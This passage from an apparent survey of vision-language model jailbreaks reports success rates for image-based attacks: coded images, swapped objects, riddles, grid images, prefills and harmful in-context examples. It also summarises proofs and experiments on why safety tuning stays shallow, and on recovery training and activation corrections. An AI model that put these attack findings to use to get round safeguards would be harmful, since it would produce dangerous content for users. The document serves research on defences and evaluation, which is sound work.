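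GPT-5 was both the judge and the model with the lowest attack success rate, which raises a concern about bias. Its judgements agreed closely with those of human experts, and the overall attack success rates based on the two sets of judgements differed by only 0.3 percentage points. However, the agreement figures cover all the models together, so GPT-5 may still have been more lenient towards its own answers.

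### The effect of a blank image

In the MMJailBench controls, a blank image raised average attack success by only 2.2 points. But an average can hide large effects in opposite directions, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found such effects in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding ones to 17 open-weight models, with and without a plain white image. They ran some models both with and without a reasoning mode, which made 22 settings in all.

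To measure how readily a model refuses, Zhang and colleagues used the criterion from signal detection theory:

$$c=-\tfrac12\bigl(z(H)+z(F)\bigr)$$

$H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and $F$ is the share of harmless ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes about 1.96. A lower $c$ means the model refuses more readily. With the blank image, Gemma-3-12B's refusal rate rose from 76.9% to 92.5% on harmful requests and from 4.5% to 15.6% on harmless ones, which lowered $c$ from about 0.48 to −0.21.

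The blank image clearly changed the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making models stricter in 10 and looser in 7.

| Model | Harmful refused, text only | With blank image | Harmless refused, text only | With blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% | 96.8% | 40.0% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 96.9% | 98.5% | 50.3% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 97.5% | 93.4% | 50.8% | 27.8% |
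| MiMo-VL-7B | 93.9% | 69.6% | 43.6% | 20.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, one VLGuard version | 61.8% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 4.8% |

An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank image in most settings, while neutral text of the same length usually did not. A text-only safety test can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is when users attach even ordinary photographs.

Li and colleagues concluded from ten models that refusal depends mainly on the text. Zhang and colleagues say their own results disprove this, but the two sets of results are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because the wording of a request can matter most while the mere presence of an image still has a large effect on some models. Li and colleagues chose harmful requests that models already refused reliably, which left little room for an image to raise refusals further. Even so, Qwen3-VL-2B refused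 85.6% of their requests without an image and 88–99% with one.

### The same request in words and in pictures

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse a harmful request when an image conveys it. The attacks rely on the image's visible content rather than on optimised pixel noise. Some put the request into a made-up code. Others replace a telling object or word with a harmless one, leaving the context to suggest the original, or set riddles whose answers complete the request. Each method also has a text version. The table shows how often at least one of up to five attempts succeeded.

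| Method | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, text | 5.7% | 10.7% | 15.1% | 89.3% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Code, image | 8.2% | 40.9% | 14.5% | 97.5% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| Swapped words, text | 16.9% | 8.1% | 19.0% | 58.8% | 39.0% | 29.5% |
| Swapped object, image | 11.5% | 4.1% | 45.6% | 52.0% | 41.1% | 35.6% |
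| Swapped writing, image | 14.4% | 12.9% | 48.6% | 32.8% | 58.1% | 51.5% |
| Riddle, text | 24.5% | 39.6% | 17.0% | 67.9% | 62.3% | 51.6% |
| Riddle, image | 13.2% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 52.2% | 38.4% | 29.6% |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to pictures. The clearest evidence is Claude Haiku 4.5's results on the coded requests. But the image version worked better than the text version in only 11 of the 24 comparisons, and the riddles worked less well as pictures on every model. Developers need to test pictures as a separate weakness, though not always a worse one than text.

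An attack can also fail because the model misunderstands the task rather than because it refuses. When the riddles changed from text to pictures, Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood the task in 60% of its answers, up from 25%, and complied in 14%, down from 40%. Most models' refusal rates hardly changed. Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks may work better on models that interpret pictures better.

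Misunderstanding can also make a gap in safety look smaller than it is. Across all attempts with the coded requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 fully complied with 3.9% of the text versions and 13.5% of the image versions. It misunderstood 37% of the image versions but almost none of the text ones. Excluding the misunderstood attempts, the compliance rates are about 4% for text and 21% for images.

Three judge models classified the answers, and all three agreed in 84.3% of cases. Of their disagreements, 3.8% were between refusal and full compliance and 35% were between misunderstanding and compliance, so the judges were much better at recognising a refusal than at deciding whether a confused answer was harmful.

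### Filtering the answer

A harmful answer usually comes out as ordinary text, however the request reached the model, so a separate filter can check it. Azulay and colleagues tested a 0.6-billion-parameter filter from the Qwen3Guard family on answers to the coded images. It rarely flagged refusals and caught most of the harmful answers, the "vast majority" according to the lay summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*.

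This result is encouraging for such a small filter, but it covers only one of the four image attacks. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the same filter had an average F1 score of 79 out of 100 on English answers. F1 accounts for both missed harmful answers and false alarms.

Filters also have trouble with content they can't read. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested five filters against eleven attacks that disguise requests, for example as symbols or writing in images. With the best single filter, at least one attack still succeeded on 66% of harmful requests to a Qwen model and 82% of those to InternVL3. The average success rate for individual attacks was only 17–20%, which greatly understates how often someone who tries all eleven can succeed.

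A text filter helps even less when the answer is a location in the picture. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared harmful requests for a written answer with versions that asked the model to mark something in the image. On three benchmarks, five models refused an average of 44–76% of the requests for text but 13–19% of the requests for a location. On one benchmark, VisionReasoner-7B's written reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, yet the model marked a target more than 99% of the time.

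### Which property of the image matters

A picture could help an attack because of its layout, its visual detail or its connection to the request. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (October 2026) tried to separate these explanations. They tested five models on 313 harmful requests, using images based on four published attacks, and kept the harmful instruction identical across the conditions they compared.

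The images contributed to the harmful answers. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the plain requests, to none of the requests with an unrelated harmless image, and to 28.4% of those with one kind of attack image, a grid in which some squares contain text from the request and nine contain other pictures.

Only one property, whether the pictures matched the request, passed Chen and colleagues' test for a separate effect. On Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing the nine pictures with ones made for a different request lowered attack success by 11.9 percentage points, with the layout and measured amount of visual detail unchanged. Most of the replacement pictures came from a different category of harm, which might have distracted the model, so the researchers repeated the test within categories. Attack success still fell by 8.9 points, from 23.2% to 14.3%. No other model showed a clear effect, though the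 tests could have missed effects smaller than about 6 to 10 points.

The number of distinct pictures had no detectable effect on attack success, which on Gemma-3-4B was 46.0% with one distinct picture and 45.4% with nine. An earlier version of the test appeared to show a rise of 46 points as the grid grew, but the smaller grids had left out the squares containing the request's text. Differences in padding and borders can also confound these comparisons. On Gemma, one such difference coincided with a 19-point gap, larger than the effect of relevant pictures on Qwen.

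Chen and colleagues also checked whether a simple filter could detect the grid attack. Neither the variety of pixel values nor the compressed file size reliably distinguished the attack's squares from ordinary photographs, so a filter would need more information about the image.

### Auditing the judge

Effects of this size could come from the judge, so Chen and colleagues had a person label 250 answers. The person agreed with the judge model on 80.0% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.594:

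$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, about 0.51. The sample was chosen to include many borderline answers, so agreement on typical answers is probably higher. Using the human labels would have changed the estimated attack success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 points without reversing the main comparisons.

Switching to another judge model changed one rate by 18 points, more than the whole effect of relevant pictures. The human audit used answers from the layout tests, so it doesn't directly check the finding about relevance. A judge that is equally harsh in both conditions wouldn't create a false difference, but one whose mistakes vary with the pictures could. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its exact size.

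### Harmless steps with an image tool

Some systems let a model call software to mark up or analyse an image while it reasons. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether using such a tool affects how the model responds to a later harmful request. The model first solved a harmless visual puzzle with the tool, then received one of 202 questions from MM-SafetyBench. The table gives attack success rates for five of the seven models tested.

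| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless text exchange | After a harmless tool step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2% | 33.2% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.1% | 38.1% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.0% | 44.1% | 21.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.6% | 44.1% | 34.7% |
| Pixtral-Large | 54.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |

Attack success fell on all seven models after the tool step, but not after a text-only exchange. The content of the picture the tool returned seems to matter little. When the researchers replaced it with noise or an unsafe-looking image, attack success on Qwen3-VL-235B was still only about 26%. They attribute the effect to a shift in the model's activations.

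Tian and colleagues did not test whether the tool step also made models refuse more harmless requests, so some of the drop could be due to general caution. Of the 202 questions, 85 concern political lobbying, government decisions, or legal, financial and health advice, where it is often debatable whether an answer is harmful. Repeating the tool test five times on Qwen3-VL-8B gave rates from 17.3% to 24.8%, so small differences between the other figures mean little. The tool step also offers no protection if an attacker can skip it.

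### Low scores that don't come from safety

A model can score well on a safety test because it didn't understand the harmful request, so *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) recommends checking comprehension before scoring safety. In Azulay and colleagues' two tests with swapped objects and writing, Qwen3-VL-32B refused 2% and 13% of attempts but misunderstood 63% and 46%. Counting every failed attack as a success for safety training would greatly overstate its effect.

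In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0% on the 313 requests with noisy images. The logs showed that the provider had blocked every request or returned an empty response. This may protect users, but the 0% is not evidence about the model's own safety tuning.

A model can also correctly refuse a request for the wrong reason. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tested for this by changing the evidence that made a scene dangerous. When the change made an unsafe situation safe, eleven models adjusted their responses correctly only 30–58% of the time. A model that keeps refusing after the danger has gone may be reacting to a suspicious word or object.

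Benchmarks also become outdated when newer models resist their attacks. *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* (2024) reported success rates of about 99% against GPT-4o. In Chen and colleagues' tests, two versions of that attack succeeded 81% and 83% of the time on GPT-4o but at most 2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The grid attack succeeded on 32% of the same requests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer who tested that model only with the older attack could easily conclude, wrongly, that image jailbreaks were nearly solved.

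Old attacks can still work much better on some models than on others. In Azulay and colleagues' tests, FigStep succeeded on 3.8% of requests to GPT-5.2 and 45.9% of those to Claude Haiku 4.5. Better vision could also make some failed attacks work. A model that can't solve a picture riddle today may get a worse safety score once it can, even if its safety training is just as strong.

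## Mathematical explanations of why tuned behaviour gives way

Attack experiments measure how often tuned behaviour gives way, but they can't show whether better training would prevent it. Several papers address that question with proofs, mostly for text-only models. A proof applies to real models only if its premises hold for them, and most of the disagreement is about the premises.

### Behaviour that tuning leaves behind

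Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a tuned model $\mathbb{P}$ as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the bad source $\mathbb{P}_-$ before the model has read any prompt. Tuning makes $\alpha$ small but not zero. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 to 1. The proof assumes that the bad source's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever text comes before. It also assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence written by the bad source has, on average, a log-probability at least $\beta$ higher under that source than under the other.

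Under these premises, some prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below $\gamma+\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ can be any small positive number. The mechanism is ordinary Bayesian updating. The model continues the text according to which source probably wrote it, and each sentence in the style of the bad source multiplies that source's odds by about $e^\beta$.

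Suppose $\beta=5$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\alpha$ is one in a billion. The formula gives 4.9, so five sentences are enough. If better tuning made $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only 1.4 more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extend the argument to some common defences. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour makes the required attack longer, roughly in proportion to the prompt's own length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the model's refusals, which count as well-behaved text. Generating $n$ answers and choosing the best one adds $\log n/\beta$ sentences to the required attack, or about one sentence for 100 answers in the example above.

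Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat to behave badly on one trait, agreeableness, and fed the copy's sentences to the original chat model. From the first few sentences, they estimated that the original would start behaving badly after about three, which was close to what happened. A system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. This result supports the mechanism for a personality trait, but refusals of dangerous requests may work differently.

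The estimated $\beta$ was also about five times larger for the tuned model than for the pretrained one. Tuning may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt, though Wolf and colleagues only conjecture this.

The proof assumes that one part of the mixture stays badly behaved after every possible text. This is a much stronger assumption than the mixture itself, because one can split any probability distribution into two parts. A model that reliably corrected itself after harmful text would have no such part. The proof also scores only the next sentence, so a single bad sentence counts as failure even if the model then stops. It covers only a model with fixed weights and no outside filter, which leaves out much of what a provider can do.

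Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, object to the single-sentence approach and work with longer passages. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous subject, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker can change only the query. They assume that tuning leaves harmful passages with some probability and that the attacker can shift the model's output distribution by a certain distance. Under these assumptions, a jailbreak very likely exists unless tuning has concentrated the model's outputs in an extremely safe region. In that case, the lower bound on the attacker's success can fall to zero or below, and the theorem no longer rules out a safe model.

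Su and colleagues attribute the weakness to the penalty on drifting from the reference model. In the solution underlying DPO, tuning multiplies each answer's reference probability by a positive factor, so no harmful answer can reach a probability of zero. Their remedy adds a safety reminder to harmful prompts when computing the reference probability. On a text-only model, this lowered average attack success on HarmBench from 42.0% with ordinary DPO to 37.0%. For persuasive prompts, the success rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.0%, which is about what it was before preference tuning. The penalty seems to explain a small part of the problem at most.

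*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) gives a different kind of impossibility proof. It represents the behaviour developers want on harmful inputs as one smooth function and the behaviour they want on harmless inputs as another. The functions are real-analytic, meaning their values on any small region determine their values everywhere connected to it. One set of parameters therefore can't match both functions exactly. But it might match both very closely, just as a steep S-shaped curve can be almost 0 on one side and almost 1 on the other, so the theorem doesn't rule out a useful level of safety.

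The starting model also limits what tuning can achieve. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best result that any tuning algorithm could achieve with a given starting model and an ideal reward model. A developer could exceed this limit by changing the starting model.

### Where training reduces harm

The arguments about leftover behaviour don't explain why tuning mainly changes the start of an answer. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) looks for the reason in the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model's parameters. Young analyses training that minimises expected harm plus a penalty for drifting from the original model.

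Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. The gradient of expected harm is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Bigl[\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The second quantity in the covariance is the score function, the direction that moves the parameters to make token $y_t$ more likely. If every possible token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and training does not favor one token over another.

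To derive this formula, Young splits the harm of an answer into the changes in expected harm that each token causes. Only the change caused by token $t$ contributes to the gradient at that position, because the changes from earlier tokens don't depend on which token is chosen at $t$ and the changes from later tokens average to zero.

An invented three-token answer illustrates this. The first token is "Sure" with probability 0.2 and "No" otherwise. After "Sure", the second token is a harmful word half the time and a harmless word half the time. The third is a full stop or an exclamation mark. The answer's harm is 1 if it contains the harmful word and 0 if it doesn't. Answers that start with "No" never contain the harmful word.

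Suppose each choice has its own parameter, the log-odds of the first option, and let $p$ be the probability of taking that option. The gradient for a choice is then the probability of reaching it, times $p(1-p)$, times the difference in expected harm between its options.

| Token | Expected harm after each option | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" or "No" | 0.5 or 0 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 |
| harmful or harmless word, after "Sure" | 1 or 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 |
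| full stop or exclamation mark | the same for both | 0 |

Young defines the harm horizon as the point after which nothing can change how harmful an answer is. In the example, it comes after the second token, so training to reduce harm provides no training signal for the third.

The example also shows why a prefill can work before the harm horizon. Suppose training lowers the probability of "Sure" to 0.01 but leaves the probability of the harmful word after it at one half. The gradient for the second token falls to 0.0025, because the model rarely produces "Sure". An attacker who prefills "Sure" still gets the harmful word half the time.

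This second effect is probably more relevant to real prefills. After a harmful opening, a model can usually still prevent most of the harm by stopping, so the harm isn't yet determined and the gradient isn't exactly zero. Young shows that the gradient becomes small when later tokens make little difference to expected harm, but the exact theorem doesn't support the conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment.

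Unlike the example, real models also use the same parameters at every position, so changes meant for the opening can affect later tokens as a side effect. Young proves that, past the harm horizon, these side effects are uncorrelated with expected harm. Young reports no experiments, but the result leads to a testable prediction that tuned and original models may differ late in a harmful answer, though the tuned model should be no more likely than the original to turn to a refusal there.

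The proposed remedy is a recovery penalty. During training, the model receives the beginnings of harmful answers, and the penalty grows with its probability of failing to produce a recovery word such as "Sorry". If the original model produces such a word with probability $p_0$, the ideal probability at position $t$, past the harm horizon, is

$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\mu\gamma_d^{\,t-1}\right).$$

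Here $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma_d$ is a discount that can weaken it at later positions. With $p_0=0.02$, $\mu=5$ and no discount ($\gamma_d=1$), the probability of recovery rises to 75%. With $\gamma_d=0.99$, it is only about 11% at token 100. A developer who wants protection deep into an answer must therefore accept larger changes to the original model there.

The calculation assumes that training can set the probabilities freely after every harmful beginning, which may not be possible with a finite network. The penalty also rewards particular words, so a model could learn to write "Sorry" and then continue with the harmful instructions.

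### Why confident predictions change little

Young's formula averages over answers that the model itself writes, while DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) analyse DPO and supervised fine-tuning directly. They argue that both mainly change the opening of an answer because the original model can already continue a refusal once it has begun.

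Their central premise, autoregressive consistency, is that for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the original model gives each next token of a training answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$. It applies to both refusals and harmful answers, so the first few words of either kind nearly determine how the model continues.

A model computes a raw score for every possible token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Let the matrix $A_t$ record how much each probability changes when each score changes. Lyu and colleagues show that its size satisfies

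$$\|A_t\|_F^2\ \le\ 1-\pi(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})^2\ <\ 2\epsilon,\qquad t>t_c.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the model gives the next token a probability of 0.99, the norm is at most about 0.14. Changing the scores then has little effect on the probabilities, so the gradient at that position is also small, as long as the scores don't respond too strongly to the parameters.

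For supervised fine-tuning, this limits how much the late tokens of a refusal can contribute to a training step. The DPO gradient sums the same kind of terms over the refusal and subtracts their sum over the harmful answer. Both log-ratios are 0 at the start of training, so DPO multiplies this difference by $\beta/2$, where $\beta$ now denotes the DPO setting. The late terms are small in both answers, so the early tokens again contribute most of the gradient.

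Lyu and colleagues extend this to many training steps by requiring each step to be small enough that the late predictions barely change. The extension is less convincing for the harmful response in a DPO pair. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$, so if training lowers a harmful token's probability from 0.99 to 0.90, the gradient grows from 0.01 to 0.10. Long or aggressive training could therefore weaken the effect the proof relies on.

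Measurements only partly support the premise. On the original Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. At that probability, the bound on the norm of $A_t$ is 0.87, which hardly restricts it. Lyu and colleagues reasonably point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would work. The measurement makes their explanation plausible, but these models' predictions are some way from the near-certain case in the theorem.

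The same idea led them to test whether an answer could turn harmful after a refusal had begun. They cut off a refusal at a random point, added a short piece of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B both went on to give harmful answers more than 75% of the time.

The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of further training. The lengths are those of the harmful text, which was 50 tokens long in training.

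| Further training | Harmful start, 25 tokens | Harmful start, 100 tokens | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| recovery from harmful starts | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| recovery from harmful insertions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training the model to recover from a harmful start only partly protected it against harmful text inside a refusal. The method in the last row takes 32 random positions, picks the one where the model most strongly favours continuing the harmful text, and trains it to refuse from there. This works well against both attacks, but both require the attacker to control part of the model's answer.

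### The incomplete-learning account

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also trace shallow tuning to weak gradients late in an answer, but for different reasons. They argue that a late token's gradient is diluted because the token depends on a longer stretch of text. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the computations behind them receive gradients from many parts of the loss. The argument is qualitative and doesn't prove how quickly gradients must shrink.

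Researchers have looked for unfinished training in "base-favored tokens", to which the original model assigns a higher probability than the tuned model does. Llama models had more of these tokens in harmful contexts than in harmless ones, about 45 versus 30 at the start of the answer and 35 versus 25 later on. But the presence of these tokens is weak evidence of missing safety training. Probabilities add up to 1, so if two models' predictions differ at all, some tokens must be more likely under the original. Most of the tokens were also punctuation, formatting and common words.

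When Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of these tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, the success rate of four-token prefills fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. They then built a similar penalty into training and tested it with longer prefills.

| Text-only model | Prefills succeeded before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
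| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on five general tests changed by at most about 1.2 points. Shallow tuning is therefore not a fixed property of these models. However, the method pushes the tuned model away from the original in general, so its success doesn't confirm that diluted gradients caused the problem.

### When both answers become less likely

As noted earlier, DPO's loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, a further weakness that is unrelated to token position. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) work out when this happens.

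Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and $g_l$ that of the rejected answer's. After one small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\bigl(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\bigr),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_l\approx C\bigl(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\bigr),$$

where $C$ is positive. The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is large when the same parameter changes make both answers more likely. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting link between the two answers gradient entanglement.

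Suppose $\|g_w\|^2=4$, $\|g_l\|^2=9$ and the inner product is 5. The preferred answer's log-probability changes by $-C$ and the rejected answer's by $-4C$. The margin grows by $3C$, so the loss falls even though both answers become less likely. Swapping the two squared norms makes the changes $+4C$ and $+C$, so both answers become more likely. The preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only when the inner product is smaller than both squared norms.

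If preference training lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, a refusal can become less likely even though it was the preferred answer in every pair. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, and the loss does not ensure that those are safe. If training raises the probability of both answers, the harmful one becomes more likely even though training appears to succeed.

Yuan and colleagues found both patterns when training on preferred and rejected summaries. The rejected summary often had the larger gradient, which made the probabilities of both summaries fall. They also showed in simplified models that the inner product of the two answers' gradients grows as the answers share more tokens. Entanglement may therefore be mild when a short refusal is paired with harmful instructions, since the two share few words. It could be stronger in datasets like SPA-VL, where both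 answers may discuss the same picture at length and differ only in how carefully they do so.

Entanglement might also help explain why Zhao and colleagues' DPO model became less likely to refuse after a harmful opening. Like their explanation, it is a reason to add a separate term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the refusal.

### Examples as evidence for harmful behaviour

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) proved for text-only models that enough examples of harmful responses in a prompt can overcome safety tuning. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the initial weight of harmful behaviour. Wolf and colleagues' bound on prompt length is the same kind of result.

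In September 2026, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, applied the idea to vision-language models. They assume that a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and that each example in the prompt shifts the odds between them. Let $q_k$ be the probability of the harmful mode after $k$ examples. Let $e_i$ be the logarithm of how many times likelier example $i$ is under the harmful mode than under the safe one, given the examples before it. Then

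$$\log\frac{q_k}{1-q_k}=\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}+e_1+e_2+\dots+e_k.$$

Examples of harmful compliance add to the sum, and examples of safe behaviour subtract from it. Suppose $\lambda=0.05$ and each harmful example adds 0.5. Six of them raise the probability of the harmful mode from 5% to about 51%. Adding two safe examples, each worth −0.5, lowers it to 28%. If better tuning reduced $\lambda$ to 0.005, an attacker could offset this with about five more harmful examples.

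The table shows attack success rates when the attack used altered images.

| Harmful examples | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.2% | 26.3% | 15.8% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 54.9% | 49.2% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| 8 | 67.6% | 57.7% | 44.5% | 47.1% |
| 12 | 72.8% | 65.0% | 52.2% | 55.5% |

Attacks succeeded more often as the number of harmful examples increased on all seven models tested. The ratio of harmful to safe examples also mattered. With two harmful examples and six safe ones, attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 27.1% of the time, almost the same as with no examples. Spreading the harmful examples over several turns of a conversation produced a similar rise.

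These results fit the general idea but are only a weak test of the formula. If every example carried equal weight and the harmful mode always produced harm, each group of four examples would add the same amount to the log-odds of success. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the first four added about 1.0 and the next four only about 0.3. The full model can account for this drop by allowing examples to overlap in meaning or the harmful mode to sometimes refuse, but with that much freedom it could also fit many other curves that rise and then level off.

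Zhang and colleagues also fitted clusters to Qwen3-VL-8B's internal activity and found that two clusters described it better than one, three or four. They take this as support for the two modes. But they recorded the activity under different mixtures of examples, so the clusters could instead reflect the kinds of prompts they used.

A defence based on this account adds safe examples for every input. This lowered attack success on Qwen3-VL-8B from 57.7% to 38.1%, but also lowered the model's average score on general tests from 72.1 to 70.3. A second version adds them only when a detector rates the input as moderately risky, and it can refuse the riskiest inputs. It lowered attack success to 25.6% and the general score only to 71.5. Some of that improvement probably comes from the detector's refusals rather than from reweighting.

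### What recovery training changes in the proofs

Several experiments, including those of Qi and colleagues, Bach and colleagues, and Lyu and colleagues, made text-only models refuse deeper into their answers. These results don't contradict the proofs about gradients, because the experiments changed what the models were trained on.

In Young's analysis, safety training has little effect on late tokens, partly because the model rarely writes harmful openings itself. Recovery examples supply those openings. They also reward the refusal directly, so training no longer depends on how much each token changes the expected harm of an answer the model would have written.

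In Lyu and colleagues' analysis, recovery examples violate the assumption that the model is confident about the next token. If the original model gives a refusal word a probability of 0.02 after harmful text, the gradient of the word's log-probability with respect to its score is 0.98. Inside an ordinary refusal, where the next word might have a probability of 0.99, the gradient is 0.01. Training can therefore have a large effect late in an answer if the examples contain something the model doesn't already expect.

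Recovery examples have helped with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the gradient proofs are best read as describing the limits of training on complete refusals and complete harmful answers. More pairs of this kind may not deepen refusal much, but developers can add other kinds of examples without changing the loss.

The experiments are a weaker answer to Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which allows prompts of any length. The theorem would not apply to a model that always recovered from harmful text, because no part of that model would stay badly behaved after every possible text. The tests with long prefills showed that recovery training has so far worked only over limited lengths.

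None of these recovery experiments used images. The gradient arguments hold for any fixed prompt, so in principle they also apply to prompts that contain an image. But an image could make a model more or less confident about how a refusal continues, which would change how well Lyu and colleagues' premise holds. Repeating their measurement of next-token probabilities on a vision-language model, with and without an image, would be a fairly easy way to test this.

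## Measurements inside models and after further training

A proof can show which weaknesses training is likely to leave, but not what a particular model computes when it receives a harmful request. With an open-weight model, researchers can record the activations at any layer, compare them across requests and change them while the model runs. They can also train the model further on other data and check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

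### Finding a direction and testing it

Researchers often use averages to look for a direction that tracks refusal, as in MMAligner, the training method that moves activations across a refusal boundary. At one layer, they subtract the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a direction, $d$. If activations for new harmful requests also lie further along $d$ than those for harmless ones, the direction tracks something that differs between the two groups. That difference could be incidental, such as length or vocabulary, and might not affect whether the model refuses.

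To test whether $d$ affects the model's behavior, researchers add a multiple of $d$ to the activation or remove the activation's component along $d$, while keeping the request and the weights the same. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) credits Arditi and colleagues (2024) with showing that a single direction controls refusal in text-only models. Adding that direction made models refuse even harmless requests.

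Such tests need a control, because any large enough change can disrupt a model. In one of Kwon's experiments on prefilled answers, replacing an activation at the start of the answer with the average for harmful requests restored refusal to 100%, but so did using the average for harmless requests. Both changes had interrupted the continuation of the prefilled answer, so the 100% was not evidence about harm.

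### How an image shifts the activations

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, used activation directions to study why images can weaken refusal. They paired each request that included an image with a text-only version, in which a caption replaced the image. On LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, a probe on the activations correctly classified text-only requests as safe or unsafe about 90% of the time. A probe trained and tested on the versions with images was correct only about 65% of the time.

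The text-trained probe labelled about 95% of the safe requests and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe in the versions with images. Adding the image had moved the activations towards those of safe text. This shift was closer to the direction from unsafe to safe text in successful attacks (cosine similarity above 0.7) than in failed ones (below 0.2), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

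Their correction, ShiftDC, removes the part of the move that lies along this safety direction, $s$. If $x_{\text{img}}$ is the activation with the image and $x_{\text{cap}}$ the activation with the caption, the corrected activation is

$$\hat x=x_{\text{img}}-\frac{\langle x_{\text{img}}-x_{\text{cap}},\,s\rangle}{\|s\|^2}\,s.$$

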